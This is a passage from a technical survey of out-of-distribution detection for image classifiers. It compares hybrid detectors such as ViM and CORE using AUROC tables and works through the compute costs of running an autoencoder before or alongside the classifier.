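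P(OOD class) = e^(αR) / (e^(αR) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The log-odds of this probability are αR + E, so ViM ranks inputs by the sum of a scaled reconstruction error and the energy. Wang and colleagues set α to the average largest logit on training images divided by the average R. If these averages are 12 and 6, α is 2. Energy alone could not separate two inputs that both have an energy of −12, but if their R values are 5 and 8, ViM scores them −2 and 4.

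Wang and colleagues tested ViM with ImageNet as ID on BiT, a large ResNet, and on a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. These are average AUROCs over four OOD datasets:

| Score | BiT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.785 | 0.949 |
| PCA error | 0.841 | 0.929 |
| ViM | 0.909 | 0.962 |

The sum did better than either part on both networks, but the gain was much smaller on the transformer, where energy alone already did well. On the iNaturalist plant photographs with BiT, ViM scored 0.893, while a score based only on probabilities reached 0.930. Wang and colleagues point out that these photographs had the smallest average PCA error of the four OOD datasets, so the added term could contribute little.

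### Do the gains hold up?

Li and colleagues questioned whether features and logits fail on different inputs. In 2025 they tested ViM and a simpler hybrid, Hybrid-Add, which sums the Mahalanobis distance and the MSP after normalising both. Hybrid-Add beat both its component scores for some networks on textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM did not consistently outperform the separate scores either.

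This broadly agrees with the earlier results, where textures also produced some of the largest gains for ViM and for Guan and colleagues. Li and colleagues point out that no combination of features and logits can make up for feature collapse.

That argument does not apply to an autoencoder that receives the original pixels. Li and colleagues combined only features and logits, so they did not test whether pixel reconstruction would help. Pixel reconstruction may not help much with near-OOD images, given READ's results on CIFAR-100. However, READ also passes its reconstructions through the classifier, so it loses any difference that the classifier's features omit.

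*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) is designed to make the two sources more distinct. It splits each feature vector into a part that points along the weights of the predicted class and a part at right angles to them. For ID images of a given class, the right-angled parts tend to point in a similar direction. CORE measures how closely a new image's right-angled part matches that direction, rescales the result and combines it with the energy in an equally weighted sum.

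Yang and colleagues tested it on five classifiers, each with eight OOD datasets. Some of the AUROCs were:

| ID and OOD data | Energy | ViM | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 0.792 | 0.720 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.895 |
| ImageNet and NINCO | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet and textures | 0.818 | 0.902 | 0.914 |
| Average over all five classifiers | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.849 |

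The CIFAR-100 rows come from a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet rows from a Swin transformer. CORE has the best average of the 17 detectors compared, but on CIFAR-10 both hybrids did worse than energy alone. Both beat energy on NINCO, however, so hybrids do not always do worse on near-OOD images.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of combining CORE's two scores. Adding them gave an average AUROC of 0.849, a smooth version of the either-alarm rule gave 0.838, and requiring both scores to be high gave 0.827. The better of the two scores averaged 0.813 on its own.

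The CORE paper argues that the method works because parts at right angles fail almost independently. Geometry doesn't guarantee this, because blurring an image could weaken both parts at once. The paper's measurements are better evidence. The correlation between CORE's two scores was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another. In one of those tests, the correlation was 0.75 for NNGuide, a hybrid that multiplies energy by a measure of similarity to nearby training images.

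Low correlation between two scores is not enough to make combining them useful, however, because random noise is also uncorrelated with a good score. Yang and colleagues say this was the problem with ComboOOD, which adds the Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance. The two scores had a correlation of −0.06 on house numbers, but the Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing. This explanation seems incomplete, because ComboOOD had an AUROC of 0.979 on the same data, well above the 0.858 they report for nearest neighbours alone.

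*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026), another hybrid, combines the original image-text model CLIP with a version adapted to the ID classes. It adds the image-text similarities from the adapted version to those from mixed pairs, which match adapted image features with original text features and vice versa. An OOD image that closely matches an ID class in the adapted version looks familiar only if it also agrees with the original version. The paper acknowledges that whether the two versions disagree more on OOD images than on ID images depends on the data and the trained model. Like CORE, it leaves open how much a pixel autoencoder would add.

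### Running costs and order of use

The extra computation and memory a hybrid needs depend mainly on whether it uses another neural network. ViM adds about as much computation as the classifier's last layer. CORE needs a few operations on the feature vector and about 8 megabytes of stored data for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes. READ needs more computation because it runs the autoencoder once and the classifier twice, on the original and reconstructed images. With ODIN's change to the image, it also needs a backward pass and another forward pass.

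*Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2023) compares the overhead of the two families on small devices. Once the classifier has run, getting the MSP only requires reading one number. An autoencoder needs an extra pass, but it can run alongside the classifier or before it. If it runs first and the reconstruction error is too high, the system can reject the input without running the classifier. An output score can't do this because it needs the classifier's logits.

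Rejecting inputs early saves computing only if it happens often enough. Suppose one autoencoder pass costs 1 unit and one classifier pass costs 10. If the autoencoder runs first and rejects a share q of inputs, the average cost is

1 + 10 × (1 − q)

With q at 5%, the average is 10.5 units, more than the 10 units for the classifier and MSP alone. Early rejection lowers the average only when q is above 10%. If the classifier uses 1,000 units, the break-even point falls to 0.1%. A diffusion-based detector that runs its network hundreds of times would rarely save compute this way.

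The rule for combining the scores also affects whether both detectors have to run. A rule that flags an input when either detector raises an alarm can stop after the first alarm, and the order of the detectors doesn't change its decisions. A sum or a trained combiner usually needs both scores, so the classifier has to run even if the reconstruction is very poor.

Weiss and Tonella also use output scores to run a large model less often. In their system, a phone or similar device runs a small model and contacts a large remote one only when the small model has low confidence. Across four tasks, halving the number of remote requests barely reduced accuracy. But an OOD input that the small model labels with high confidence would never reach the large model or the second detector that checks the large model's predictions. An autoencoder on the device could catch some of those inputs, but it would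 have to run on every input the small model accepts.
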